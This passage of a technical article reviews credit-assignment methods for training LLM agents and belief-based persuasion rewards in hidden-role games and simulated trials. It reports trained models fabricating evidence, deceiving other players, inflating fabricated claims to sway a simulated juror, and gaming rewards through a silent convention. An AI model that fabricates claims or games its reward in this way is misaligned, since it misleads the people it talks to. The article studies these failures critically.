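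The error tends to average out over many rollouts. Suppose half of an agent's attempts open with a good query and succeed 40% of the time, while the other half open with a poor one and succeed 10% of the time. The overall success rate is 25%, as before. The good query's average advantage is $(0.40 - 0.25)/0.433 = +0.35$, and the poor query's is −0.35, so training favours the good query on average. But the good query still receives a negative advantage in the 60% of its rollouts that fail, so it takes many attempts to separate the query's effect from that of everything that happened afterwards.

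Longer rollouts make this worse. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) notes that one attempt at a household task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, can take 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens.

Not all methods with similar names address this problem. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* uses "turn-level reward normalization", which still gives every token within a rollout the same value. It counts each rollout's reward once per turn when computing the group's mean and standard deviation. If the two successes took three turns each and the six failures took six each, the mean falls from 0.25 to 0.14, and the advantages become +2.45 for successes and −0.41 for failures.

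### Predicting the result after each turn

A critic can give different turns different credit. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the advantage of a turn is roughly the change in the critic's prediction:

$$A_t \approx V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t).$$

$V(h_t)$ is the predicted reward given the history so far, and on the last turn the actual reward replaces $V(h_{t+1})$. Suppose the critic predicts a 30% chance of success before the first search and 70% once the agent has found Camus. The query then gets +0.4, even though the rollout fails, and the wrong answer that follows gets −0.7. In practice, Jin and colleagues use generalized advantage estimation, which blends these one-turn changes with comparisons over several turns to rely less on any single prediction.

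All this assumes that the critic can predict the return of an unfinished rollout. If its prediction doesn't change when the agent finds the director's name, the query that found it gets no credit.

Experiments comparing PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO have given mixed results. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes on ALFWorld, with three training runs per method. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 80.4% of tasks with PPO and 77.6% with GRPO, a difference well within the variation between runs. The 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 54.4% with PPO and 72.8% with GRPO.

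Jin and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO on four versions of Qwen2.5. PPO was clearly better on the 7-billion-parameter model without instruction training, which scored 43.1% with PPO and 35.0% with GRPO. GRPO was about one percentage point better on the other three. GRPO also learned faster, but its reward eventually collapsed, while PPO's stayed steady. PPO's critic therefore doesn't guarantee better results, even though it lets PPO distinguish between turns, which GRPO can't do.

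*VETTA* (2026) gives the critic two outputs. One estimates the value of complete responses across the interaction, and the other estimates value token by token within a response. The method centres the advantages within each response before combining them for the PPO update. This design suits agent tasks, where the environment reacts to a whole query or message but the model produces it one token at a time.

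### Comparing different actions on the same turn

A trainer can also measure the value of a turn directly. *RTPO* (2026) returns to a chosen point in a rollout, has the model write several alternative responses there, and continues each branch to the end. The branches share the same past, so differences in their results can come only from the new response or from later chance. The advantage of a response is its estimated value minus the average for that point.

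The environment must allow this kind of rewinding, which is easy with a fixed document collection or a simulated game but impossible in a live conversation with people. Later mistakes can also hide the value of a good response, because every branch may score zero if the agent cannot yet finish the task. *RTPO* tries to reduce this noise by estimating the immediate value of a turn separately from the value of what follows. To limit computation, the method branches at only some turns, since seven extra branches at each of ten turns would add 70 partial rollouts.

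Other methods score the turns of an ordinary rollout without branching. *TRACE* (2026) assigns credit to each tool call, since that is when the agent's information changes. *AgentOPSD* uses the group's success rate as its initial estimate of the agent's chance of success. It revises this estimate after every turn by comparing the model's token probabilities with a teacher model's, and adjusts the turn's advantage according to the size of the revision.

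Rewarding individual turns does not always help. Xu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and tested it on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The model answered 23.2% of the questions before training and 32.0% after training with ordinary GRPO. It reached only 28.5% with IGPO, which rewards each turn for making the correct answer more probable. With this many questions, sampling error is about 1.3 percentage points on each figure, so the difference between GRPO and IGPO is probably real for these two trained models. It may not hold for other models or settings, and IGPO was a competitor to the researchers' own method.

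That method, Mosaic, assigns credit to larger units. When an agent's context fills up, it writes a summary and starts a new session from it. Mosaic measures how much each session raised the probability of the correct answer, and adds a fraction of this increase to the rollout's overall advantage. It answered 38.9% of questions, compared with 35.3% for a version of GRPO that gave every session the same advantage. In a second setup, where the agent delegated subtasks to copies of itself, the gain was only one point. Mosaic also adjusts advantages for the number of sessions, which favours shorter successful rollouts, so the improvement cannot be attributed to session-level credit alone.

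### GiGPO: using states that occur more than once

Separate attempts at the same task often reach the same state. GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization), which Feng and colleagues proposed, uses these repeated states instead of extra branches. After collecting a normal GRPO group, it finds environment states that occurred more than once, within a rollout or across several, and compares the actions the agent took from each one.

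For each action, it computes the return, meaning the discounted sum of later rewards. The step-level advantage $A^S$ is this return minus the average return of all actions from the same state, optionally divided by their standard deviation. GiGPO adds it to the usual advantage for the whole rollout, $A^E$:

$$A = A^E + \omega A^S.$$

The weight $\omega$ was 1 in the experiments.

In an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent sees a page of results in one rollout, clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. In another rollout, it sees the same page, clicks "next page" and never finds the product. Suppose a successful purchase is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies this by 0.9. Clicking the right item, one step before the purchase, has a return of 0.9. Clicking the wrong item, three steps before, has a return of 0.73, and clicking "next page"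 has a return of 0. The average of the three returns is 0.54, so without division by the standard deviation the step-level advantages are +0.36, +0.19 and −0.54.

The ranking is correct, but the wrong item still gets a positive score because the agent recovered after choosing it. GiGPO measures how well things went after an action, which can differ from how much the action helped.

On ALFWorld, GiGPO reached 90.8% with the 7-billion-parameter model and 86.7% with the smaller one, 13 and 14 percentage points above GRPO. On WebShop, it raised the rate of successful purchases by 7 to 11 points, depending on the model and on whether the researchers divided by the standard deviation. These are averages over three training runs, and the ALFWorld gains are much larger than the variation between runs. Removing either kind of advantage made the results worse. The extra calculation took 0.54 seconds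 in a training iteration of about 363 seconds, or roughly 0.15%. (The paper gives a figure below 0.002%, which does not match these times.)

ALFWorld suits the method unusually well because agents keep returning to the same few rooms, and over 65% of the groups of matching states contained at least two actions. Where no state recurs, $A^S$ is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO. This would usually happen in Werewolf, because two free-form conversations almost never produce the same transcript.

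Less strict matching would find more repeated states, but the software would then need a test of whether two states are equivalent, as *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) makes explicit. The test can also wrongly treat different states as equivalent. For example, two search agents might be on the same page when only one has already found the director's name, so their best next actions differ.

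### Methods in use in the second half of 2026

Group-based methods remained the common starting point in research on language-model agents. *TAPO* (2026) attributes their wide use to savings in memory and computation. *Self-Credit*, *AgentOPSD* and Mosaic all start from GRPO and change how it distributes credit, and Mosaic still uses groups of eight. GiGPO had become an established alternative. *State2State* (2026) proposes an extra training stage before reinforcement learning and uses GiGPO to test whether that stage still helps when the algorithm already assigns credit step by step.

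Some methods still use critics. *VETTA* trains one for PPO, and Xu and colleagues point to SAO, a 2026 method that needs only one rollout per task because it uses a learned value model. This avoids a drawback of groups, since a trainer using GRPO cannot compute any advantage until enough attempts at the same task have finished, and some take far longer than others. These are all research papers, and they give little indication of which algorithms the largest developers use for their commercial models.

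## Rewarding a message by its effect on other players' beliefs

When a whole game produces one score, it takes many rollouts to learn which messages helped. A shortcut is to measure what the listeners believe before and after each message in a discussion and reward the speaker for the difference. Sarkar and colleagues trained their Among Us players this way.

The players run on RWKV, a recurrent language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It carries a compressed memory of earlier text forward instead of looking back over all of it, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the game gets. This matters because one player's transcript often reaches tens of thousands of tokens. The researchers trained four crewmates and one imposter with PPO on a single graphics processor, and no model needed more than 48 hours. The game itself gave crewmates +1 for a win and −1 for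 a loss, plus rewards for completing tasks.

### Teaching crewmates to listen

Before a discussion begins and after each message, the software asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for at that point and records the probability that the model assigns to each answer. The survey has no effect on the game. In their poster, Sarkar and colleagues call these voting probabilities a proxy for belief.

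The software knows who the imposter is, so it can use each survey as a lesson. The listening loss for one crewmate is

$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\log \pi_\theta(q \mid h).$$

Here $q$ is a vote for the true imposter and $h$ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard so far. A crewmate that gives the imposter a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives the imposter 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Training lowers the loss by raising that probability. This is supervised learning, so it works even if the crewmate would almost never have voted correctly by itself. It also doesn't need recordings of human players.

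Listening training alone raised the rate at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model identified the imposter from 20% to 62%. Model size mattered much less. After the same training, a model with 169 million parameters reached 60% and one with 7 billion reached 65%. In the games used for this training, the players moved at random and the untrained model wrote their messages. The crewmates therefore probably learned more from what they saw, such as a killing or someone leaving a room, than from what others told them.

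### Rewarding crewmates for speaking

There is no list of correct messages to learn from, so Sarkar and colleagues used reinforcement learning for speech. They add up the probabilities that all living crewmates give the true imposter:

$$B_t = \sum_{k \in C_t} \pi_k(q \mid h_k).$$

$C_t$ is the set of living crewmates and $h_k$ is what crewmate $k$ has seen and heard. The speaker's reward is the change in this sum since the previous survey:

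$$r_t = B_t - B_{t'}.$$

Suppose four crewmates and the imposter are alive. At first, each crewmate suspects the other four players equally and so gives the imposter a probability of 0.25, for a sum of 1.0. After one crewmate speaks, the four probabilities become 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.55. The sum is now 1.5, so the speaker earns 0.5. The sum includes the speaker's own probability, but most of the reward will usually come from changing other players' minds.

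Imposters receive the same quantity with its sign reversed. If the imposter replies with an accusation that lowers the sum from 1.5 to 1.2, it earns 0.3. A crewmate who then restores the sum to 1.5 also earns 0.3. The changes over a whole discussion add up to the final sum minus the initial one, but each speaker receives credit only for the changes its own messages produce.

### The missing term for truth

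The reward depends on the listeners' votes and the imposter's identity, not on whether the message is true. A crewmate who saw Green leave the room containing the body and a crewmate who made this up earn the same reward if their messages change the listeners' votes by the same amount. A true observation that casts suspicion on an innocent player earns a negative reward.

Crewmates can gain reward by inventing evidence even when they are unsure who the imposter is. For example, a single listener might suspect four players equally, and a plain accusation might raise the accused player's probability from 0.25 to 0.55 and lower each of the others by 0.10. The accuser earns 0.30 if the accused is the imposter and loses 0.10 otherwise, so an accuser who is right half the time earns 0.10 on average. If a made-up sighting doubles the effect on the listener, the average reward doubles to 0.20. A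 more convincing message raises the average reward of any crewmate whose accusations are right more than one time in four.

The listening loss only partly counteracts this. It trains crewmates to discount claims that tend to point to the wrong player. But if speakers mostly invent sightings of players they have good reason to suspect, these false claims still help listeners find the imposter, so listeners have no reason to ignore them.

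The trained crewmates invented evidence. Sarkar and colleagues report that they often stated whatever was most likely to win votes against the real imposter. In one published transcript, Yellow finds Purple's body in room (2,0). Green then announces that Red killed Blue in a different room. Blue, who is alive, speaks next and agrees that Red is the imposter. Red is the imposter, and the group votes Red out.

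Green's message looks more like confusion than a planned lie. Sarkar and colleagues are unsure whether these statements result from a small model's poor recall or would persist in larger models. Either way, the reward reinforces such statements when they work. The researchers consider the behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game and name truthfulness as a goal for later research.

### What listening and speaking each contributed

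The researchers trained crewmates with different combinations of rewards and losses to test the effect of each part of their method. They ran each training procedure with three random seeds. In the tests, a model trained only to listen controlled the imposter and one of the crewmates, so the imposter had not yet learned to deceive.

The untrained 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models each won less than 20% of games. Crewmates trained with plain reinforcement learning did much better but still struggled to identify the imposter. Even when training started from a model that had already learned to listen, the model quickly lost this ability and voted for every player with equal probability, because the win-or-loss reward did too little to reinforce good voting.

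Adding the listening loss to reinforcement learning greatly raised the win rate. The full method, which trains both listening and speaking, won about twice as often as plain reinforcement learning and more than three times as often as the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. The ranking mostly held in other room layouts and with different numbers of tasks and players.

The speaking reward accounted for only a small part of this. Sarkar and colleagues point out that crewmates without it already produced coherent messages and often shared their suspicions, so better listeners could benefit from discussion anyway. The comparison is also imperfect because, for stability, they gave the listening loss a weight of 3.0 in the full method but only 0.1 in the version without the speaking reward. The small gap between the two versions may therefore reflect the different weights as well as the speaking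 reward.

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison outside hidden-role games. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to persuade a simulated person to accept a proposal about, for example, healthcare or personal finance. After each exchange, the software privately asked the simulated person three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. The persuader earned a reward based on how the probabilities of the answers changed.

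The persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios when training combined this belief reward with a reward for the final result, compared with 35.8% without the belief reward and 19.2% with the belief reward alone. Doubling the weight of the belief reward reduced acceptance from 52.5% to 30.0%. These results come from individual training runs, but they are consistent with how the belief reward is calculated. Over a conversation, the belief rewards add up to half the difference between the listener's final and initial beliefs, so a persuader can collect nearly all of them by making the listener well disposed without getting it to agree. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues ran larger tests of intermediate rewards in Werewolf and Avalon.

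### Imposters that learn to answer back

A crewmate strategy that beats a fixed imposter may fail against one that adapts. Sarkar and colleagues therefore continued with self-play, training each side against earlier versions of the other. The imposters learned to win and to lower the crewmates' belief that the true culprit was guilty.

When these imposters shifted blame onto a crewmate, they copied the style of the crewmates' accusations. This sometimes worked because crewmates who had not seen the killing tended to support other players' claims. In one transcript, three players remain and the imposter, Pink, names Orange as the likely culprit. Purple, the other crewmate, accuses Pink, but Orange then accuses Purple. Orange loses the vote two to one, and Pink wins the game. In another transcript, the accused imposter tries the same move, but the others vote it out.

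After a few rounds of self-play, the crewmates' win rate in the standard game settled between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the seed. The crewmates already had most of their resistance to adaptive imposters after the first round, when they had trained only against a fixed imposter. The researchers conclude that the crewmates' strategy is robust.

That conclusion applies only to imposters built on the same small model and trained with the same algorithm. A larger model or a person might deceive in ways that this training never produced. Results varied little across three seeds, so the finding is unlikely to depend on one lucky run.

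### A team that won by staying silent

Training went wrong in several ways before the researchers settled on their final method.

When the KL penalty was too weak, every model trained by reinforcement learning stopped writing in English within a few rounds. The players wrote random tokens during discussions and no longer improved. The final method needed a carefully chosen weight for the penalty.

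When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned a convention of sending a blank line on their turns and voting for whoever spoke, which only the imposter did. In a related strategy, the crewmates all waited in the starting room, where they could either witness the killing or vote out whoever left. These teams won almost every game in the first round of training, though an imposter who knew the convention could easily have defeated it.

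The belief reward does not prevent this, and can encourage it. Suppose three crewmates and the imposter are alive, and each crewmate suspects the other three players equally. Once the convention exists, a blank line from one crewmate shows the other two that the sender is innocent. Each of them then has two suspects left, so the probability they give the imposter rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The sender receives a reward of about 0.33.

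Sarkar and colleagues solved the problem by always including one crewmate that had been trained only to listen and whose weights were frozen, so it could not adopt the others' convention. Voting out anyone who spoke would have risked ejecting an innocent player, so the other crewmates had to find strategies that also worked with a teammate who did not share their convention.

The third failure came from the way the model chose actions. Each legal move, such as going north or reporting a body, corresponded to a single token. Reinforcement learning made useful action tokens more probable everywhere, and they began to appear in conversation. A world-modelling loss fixed this by training the model to predict the next observation from the environment, whereas the usual practice is to mask text that the agent did not write. The loss keeps the model practised at predicting ordinary sentences, so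 that action tokens do not replace them in conversation. It does not reward the agent for the text of successful games.

The researchers noticed that this loss also made the crewmates' messages resemble the game's own observations. For example, a crewmate might write that Green "is leaving Room (0,1)". This helps other players understand real evidence. It may also have made it easier for the model to produce false evidence, since it was learning to word messages like sightings whether or not it had seen anything.

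### Treating each message as a leader's move

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, measure a message's effect on only one listener, the player who speaks next. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Leading the Follower*. Both titles refer to Stackelberg competition, an economic model in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it and responds. In a discussion, the current speaker is the leader. It cannot take its message back, but it can predict the reply and choose what to say accordingly.

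*The Stackelberg Speaker* trains a separate model, called the Refiner, to rewrite messages. Training on one speaking turn has four steps:

1. A commercial language model lists three replies that the speaker would like to hear from the next player and three that it would not. It also writes a first version of the message.
2. The Refiner, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, writes eight alternatives.
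3. A frozen model, called the Measurer, takes the part of the next player. It computes how probable each of the six replies would be after each alternative.
4. GRPO updates the Refiner using the scores of the eight alternatives.

The score of a message $u$ is

$$R(u) = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \log P(v_j^{+} \mid u) - \sum_{j=1}^{3} \log P(v_j^{-} \mid u),$$

where $v_j^{+}$ are the desired replies and $v_j^{-}$ the undesired ones. The probabilities also depend on the rules, the earlier conversation and the next player's role, which the Measurer knows during training. Making one desired reply ten times as probable adds 2.3 to the score, and so does making one undesired reply ten times less probable.

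The training turns come from recorded games, with 4,000 for each type of game. No game continues from a rewritten message, so the Refiner never learns from votes or wins. The researchers argue that the next player's reply influences later speakers and finally the vote. Relying on that reply makes training much simpler, but it can be misleading evidence of influence, since a werewolf may agree with a villager aloud and then vote for someone else.

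The two studies also reward different kinds of influence. In Among Us, a crewmate earns a reward only when others become more suspicious of the actual imposter. The Refiner's reward depends on how well a message draws the replies the speaker wants. If a villager wrongly suspects an innocent player, the message still counts as a success when the next player agrees. A werewolf will often want a reply that shows its deception has worked.

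### Results in Werewolf, Avalon and One Night Werewolf

Zheng and colleagues tested the Refiner in seven-player Werewolf and in five-player Avalon and One Night Werewolf. In each game, they attached it to two existing agents. One was ReAct, which prompts a model to reason before acting. The other was the strongest rival agent, which was the latent space policy optimization agent in Werewolf, Strategist in Avalon, and an agent that uses reinforcement learning to choose its discussion strategy in One Night Werewolf. They ran 500 matches of each game, drawing players at random from a pool of all the agents.

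| Game and side | ReAct | ReAct with Refiner | Strongest rival | Rival with Refiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, village | 17.5% | 22.6% | 24.9% | 29.1% |
| Werewolf, werewolves | 79.0% | 82.1% | 72.8% | 84.2% |
| Avalon, good | 70.5% | 73.1% | 77.6% | 78.5% |
| Avalon, evil | 16.0% | 30.9% | 27.0% | 35.2% |
| One Night Werewolf, village | 56.1% | 61.7% | 54.2% | 55.2% |
| One Night Werewolf, werewolf | 40.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 50.6% |

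The Refiner improved eleven of the twelve win rates. Many of the gains are small for the number of matches, however. In Werewolf, each type of agent filled about 580 seats. The rival's overall win rate rose from 38.6% to 44.7%, roughly twice the sampling error of the difference, and teammates' shared results make the true uncertainty larger. The overall gains in One Night Werewolf, of two and three points, could easily be chance. (The published overall scores for that game fit the rules only if the village and werewolf columns are the wrong way round.)

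The effect was larger when everyone on one team used the Refiner and everyone on the other used plain ReAct. In 50 matches for each side, the village's win rate in Werewolf rose from 18% to 52%, and evil's in Avalon rose from 16% to 50%. The good side in Avalon stayed at 72%. Rewarding only the desired replies gave most of the benefit, with win rates of 46% for the village and 42% for evil, while penalising only the undesired replies gave almost none. One possible reason is that a message can avoid an undesired reply in many ways, most of which don't help produce a desired one.

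Asking a model to be persuasive did not have the same effect as training it. When the untrained Refiner or the commercial model rewrote the messages, the village won only 22% of its Werewolf games. The researchers also measured how similar in meaning the next player's replies were to the desired ones. The similarity score rose from 0.53 before training to 0.73 after three passes through the data. This is more direct evidence of influence than a win rate, though it does not show which feature of the messages influenced the player.

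Part of the gain may come from longer messages. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that training made the messages longer, and suggest that the Refiner added rhetorical detail to raise its score. The original messages were limited to 100 words, but the published instructions to the Refiner set no word limit. A test with messages of a fixed length would show how much of the gain came from better arguments.

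Sixteen volunteers also played against these agents, each playing five games of Werewolf with six artificial players. The strongest agent won 44.1% of its games with the Refiner and 41.3% without it, while the humans won 40.0%. With only 80 games, these differences are too small to rank the players. Human players cast an average of 0.39 votes per game against the agent with the Refiner and 0.54 without it, which suggests that the rewritten messages attracted slightly less suspicion.

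In one example from One Night Werewolf, the agent steals a card that puts it on the werewolf side, then looks at the card and learns its new role. The Refiner turns a bare accusation into a long chain of deductions that directs suspicion at a villager. The next player answers that the logic seems wrong. Zheng and colleagues count the resulting confusion as a success, and the reply closely matches one of the desired replies, even though the deception did not make the next player believe the agent's theory.

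### Testing a reward for persuasion alone

Both studies used games where lying is normal, so it is hard to tell how much the reward itself contributed to dishonesty. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. A model acts as the prosecutor and uses a fixed list of evidence to try to convince a simulated juror to convict over three rounds. Its reward is the change in the juror's probability of conviction from start to finish, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

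When the juror's belief started at 10%, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, although nobody had instructed the models to fabricate. The tactics most strongly associated with a large shift in belief included false claims and misrepresented evidence, but also some honest ones, such as logical argument, and the reward did not distinguish honest tactics from dishonest ones. Another language model, which also played the juror, made the counts by auditing the transcripts, so they are less certain than counts by independent human readers would be.

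Wei and colleagues also addressed a question that Sarkar and colleagues had left open, whether false statements are lies or mistakes. They presented the models with fabricated claims and asked whether each was true. As training progressed, the models accepted more of the same claims as true, and they made more errors when the question came in the middle of the prosecutor's argument. Some fabrication was therefore a failure to recognise what the evidence contained, but in other cases the models had used claims they could identify as false.

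The researchers then added a penalty of the kind that the Among Us reward lacks, subtracting 0.3 for each type of dishonest or coercive tactic that the auditor found. This cut such tactics per game by more than half, but the models' persuasiveness improved by only about 26%. Distortions of the evidence were harder to remove than coercive language. Models trained to recognise fabricated claims, but not penalised for using them, became almost perfect at detecting them and still used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before.

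## Choosing between the final result and intermediate rewards in social deduction games

Players in a hidden-role game have to infer other players' roles or future decisions from what they say and do (social reading) and change other players' beliefs or votes through what they say themselves (social influence). Training software can score reading immediately, but it can score influence only after the other players have reacted. It can also reward only wins and leave the agent to discover that reading and influence help.

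Zhang, Zhai and colleagues tried these options on several open models. They conclude that agents learn unreliably from wins and losses, but do learn from intermediate rewards for reading and influence. Their results are good evidence that agents can learn from the intermediate rewards, but the researchers never compare the two kinds of reward under equal conditions.

### Training on wins and losses in six games

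In the first experiment, the model in training controlled one player, whose role changed from game to game, and fixed, untrained models controlled the other players. The model received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. The six games were Werewolf; One Night Werewolf; Avalon; Secret Hitler, where a hidden minority tries to pass its policies through an elected government; Spyfall, where players question one another to expose a spy; and Deception: Murder in Hong Kong, where players use clues to identify a murderer.

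| Game | Average reward during training |
|---|---|
| Werewolf | peaked near 0.88, ended near 0.38 |
| One Night Werewolf | averaged 0.52, ended close to its starting value |
| Avalon | started near 0.23, averaged 0.25, ended near 0.39 |
| Secret Hitler | averaged 0.61, ended near 0.63 |
| Spyfall | averaged 0.40, ended near 0.50 |
| Deception | peaked near 0.75, averaged 0.48, ended near 0.50 |

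The agent in Secret Hitler probably won often from early on and learned little, because its final win rate was only 0.02 above its average over training. An agent that improves a lot should finish well above its average. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless regard Secret Hitler as the clearest success, and suggest that its elections and policies leave firmer evidence about which side each player is on.

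Some of the instability in the other games may be noise. Many of the reported values, such as 0.88, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.38, are close to multiples of one-eighth, as they would be if each point averaged eight games. If so, an agent that always had a 50% chance of winning would win at least seven of eight games in about one batch in 28. The peak of 0.88 in Werewolf is therefore weak evidence that the agent found a good strategy and then lost it.

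The final result of a game reveals little about any one decision in it. Suppose a better vote raises a villager's chance of winning from 30% to 35%. Detecting that difference from wins and losses alone would take about 700 games with the better vote and 700 without it, whereas software that scores the vote directly can detect the difference after one game.

### Why the Assassin learned from wins alone

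Zhang and colleagues repeated the Avalon experiment with the agent's role fixed. With the win-or-loss reward, the Assassin improved clearly and steadily, but Merlin, the Servant and the Minion (an evil player who doesn't make the final guess) did not.

Once the Assassin has to guess who Merlin is, that guess determines the whole reward, and no other player makes a decision after it. A random guess among three good players is right a third of the time, so even an unskilled Assassin produces both wins and losses for the algorithm to compare.

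The trained Assassin also wrote less and less, giving short replies of agreement during discussions and votes and saving its effort for the guess. Its training did not reward brevity, but most of what the Assassin said earlier in the game had little effect on its chance of winning.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a case of the Assassin winning by reading other players. The skill may be narrower, because the models playing Merlin never changed during training. The Assassin could have learned one model's habits, such as how it hints at who is evil. Testing the Assassin against a different model as Merlin would show whether it can read players more generally.

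### Rewarding an agent for reading other players

Zhang and colleagues trained reading separately from the rest of the game. The model saw part of a transcript and predicted which team each player was on in Avalon, or which players were the werewolves in Werewolf, and its reward depended on the prediction's accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in Avalon rose from about 0.55 to 0.78. In a five-player game with two evil players, calling everyone good would score 0.60, so the model went from no better than a trivial strategy to well above it.

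Training helped most late in the game. Before training, the model judged players' teams correctly about 58% of the time at the first mission, 48% at the second and 41% at the third. Its accuracy may have fallen, despite the growing evidence, because it handled longer transcripts poorly. After training, the figures were 71%, 85% and 80%.

Werewolf showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues measured the model's predictions with the F1 score, which combines the share of named suspects who are werewolves with the share of werewolves who are named. If there are three werewolves and an agent names two suspects, one of them correctly, those shares are 1/2 and 1/3, which gives an F1 score of 0.4. Training raised the score from about 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. If the model had only learned the right answer format, the gain would probably have been similar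 every day, unless long transcripts had caused more format errors.

The improvement was repeatable, with the reward rising by 15 to 36 percentage points in each of four independent Werewolf runs. Zhang and colleagues also claim that training improved predictions of other players' future decisions, but they report scores only for hidden roles in their reading experiments.

Scoring beliefs against the true roles can reward a lucky guess and penalise justified uncertainty. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with a judge that is given the answer, in tasks where an agent gathers evidence before answering. Suppose the evidence in a Werewolf game leaves two players equally likely to be the only werewolf. An agent that names the right one by luck gets an F1 score of 1, one that names both gets 0.67, and one that names the wrong player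 gets 0. Naming both is still the better policy over many games, since guessing averages 0.5. But when the agent must name a single role and the software checks for an exact match, it gets no reward for expressing doubt. The listening loss in the Among Us experiment avoids this problem because it uses probabilities, and honest probabilities give the lowest loss on average.

Sin and colleagues instead calculate which answers are still consistent with the evidence, and reward the agent for continuing or stopping accordingly. On visual puzzles, this improved three models on three benchmarks by an average of 17.1%. Training on the final answer alone made the models worse on average. The same calculation would be difficult in Werewolf because it would require the probability of each remark under every possible assignment of roles.

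### Rewarding an agent for changing votes

In the first influence task, the trained model played the Minion in One Night Werewolf and tried to direct votes away from the werewolf. It chose a target during the discussion, and its reward depended on how much the other players' votes concentrated on that target and avoided the werewolf. The share of votes for the target rose by 2.1 to 28.7 percentage points across five models.

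A Minion that chooses its own target can raise the share of votes for that target without persuading anyone, by noticing whom other players already suspect and naming the same player. The share of votes that avoided the werewolf is better evidence of influence, because it doesn't depend on which target the Minion names. That share rose by 36.5 points for DeepSeek-7B and 12.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only about 3 for the other three models.

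Results also varied between runs of the same model. In four runs, Qwen2.5-7B's gain in target votes ranged from 7.0 to 26.3 points. The gains of 2.1 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.2 points for Qwen2.5-14B are small compared with this variation.

The second task separates influence from prediction more cleanly. In Avalon, the other players vote on a proposed team, the trained model makes one public statement, and the others vote again. The model's reward depends on whether the second vote has the desired result and on how many votes moved in that direction. The desired result became 10.6 to 21.3 points more common during training. This improvement is unlikely to come from any players who would have changed their votes whatever they heard, because such changes should be equally common early and late in training.

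| Model | Reading, Avalon | Reading, Werewolf | Gain in target votes | Gain in team approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 to 0.78 | 0.46 to 0.65 | 11.8 points | 21.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.47 to 0.65 | 3.2 points | 12.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.33 to 0.44 | 2.1 points | 10.6 points |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0.29 to 0.50 | 5.8 points | 18.1 points |
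| DeepSeek-7B | unfinished | 0.29 to 0.38 | 28.7 points | 16.3 points |

The DeepSeek-7B result for Avalon is missing because the curve Zhang and colleagues published is, in their words, a "placeholder" for a run that had not finished. In earlier runs, the reward had made the model trade accuracy on good players against its ability to spot evil ones. The paper also lists Llama-3.1-8B among its models where the results show DeepSeek-7B.

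DeepSeek-7B improved least at reading Werewolf transcripts and most at steering votes, which suggests that the two abilities can develop separately. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) independently supports this idea with a four-player version of Mafia that has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. The researchers estimated three abilities for each of ten models: detecting the liar, which is a form of reading, and deceiving and disclosing what one knows, which are forms of influence. These 30 estimates predict the mafioso's chance of winning for all 1,000 ways of assigning the models to the three kinds of role. On 140 combinations that the researchers tested, the predictions had a 76.6% lower Brier score (the average squared error of a probability forecast) than a random baseline.

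Influence can do harm if the speaker reads the game badly, because a persuasive villager who suspects the wrong player helps the werewolves. In the prompting experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 21% to 12% when they told it only to plan the effect of its messages, but rose to 34% when they also told it to keep explicit beliefs.

### Training a whole team on both rewards

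For full games, Zhang and colleagues gave the model in training control of every player on one side and combined several rewards:

$$R = \lambda_1 R_{\text{read}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{inf}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{aux}} - \lambda_4 P_{\text{format}} - \lambda_5 P_{\text{leak}}.$$

$R_{\text{read}}$ is the average score for the beliefs that agents state at selected points. $R_{\text{inf}}$ measures how often other players' later decisions move in the direction the speaker intended. $R_{\text{aux}}$ rewards useful events, such as voting out an adversary or protecting a teammate. The two penalties are for invalid output and for illegally revealing secret information in public. The weights $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_5$ set the relative importance of these five terms, and there was no separate reward for winning.

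The win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from almost zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon. The reading score in six-player Werewolf rose from about 0.05 to 0.70. Some of the early rise may come from learning to state beliefs in the required format, since untrained models had scored between 0.29 and 0.47 on Werewolf transcripts. Zhang and colleagues do not name the model they trained in these runs.

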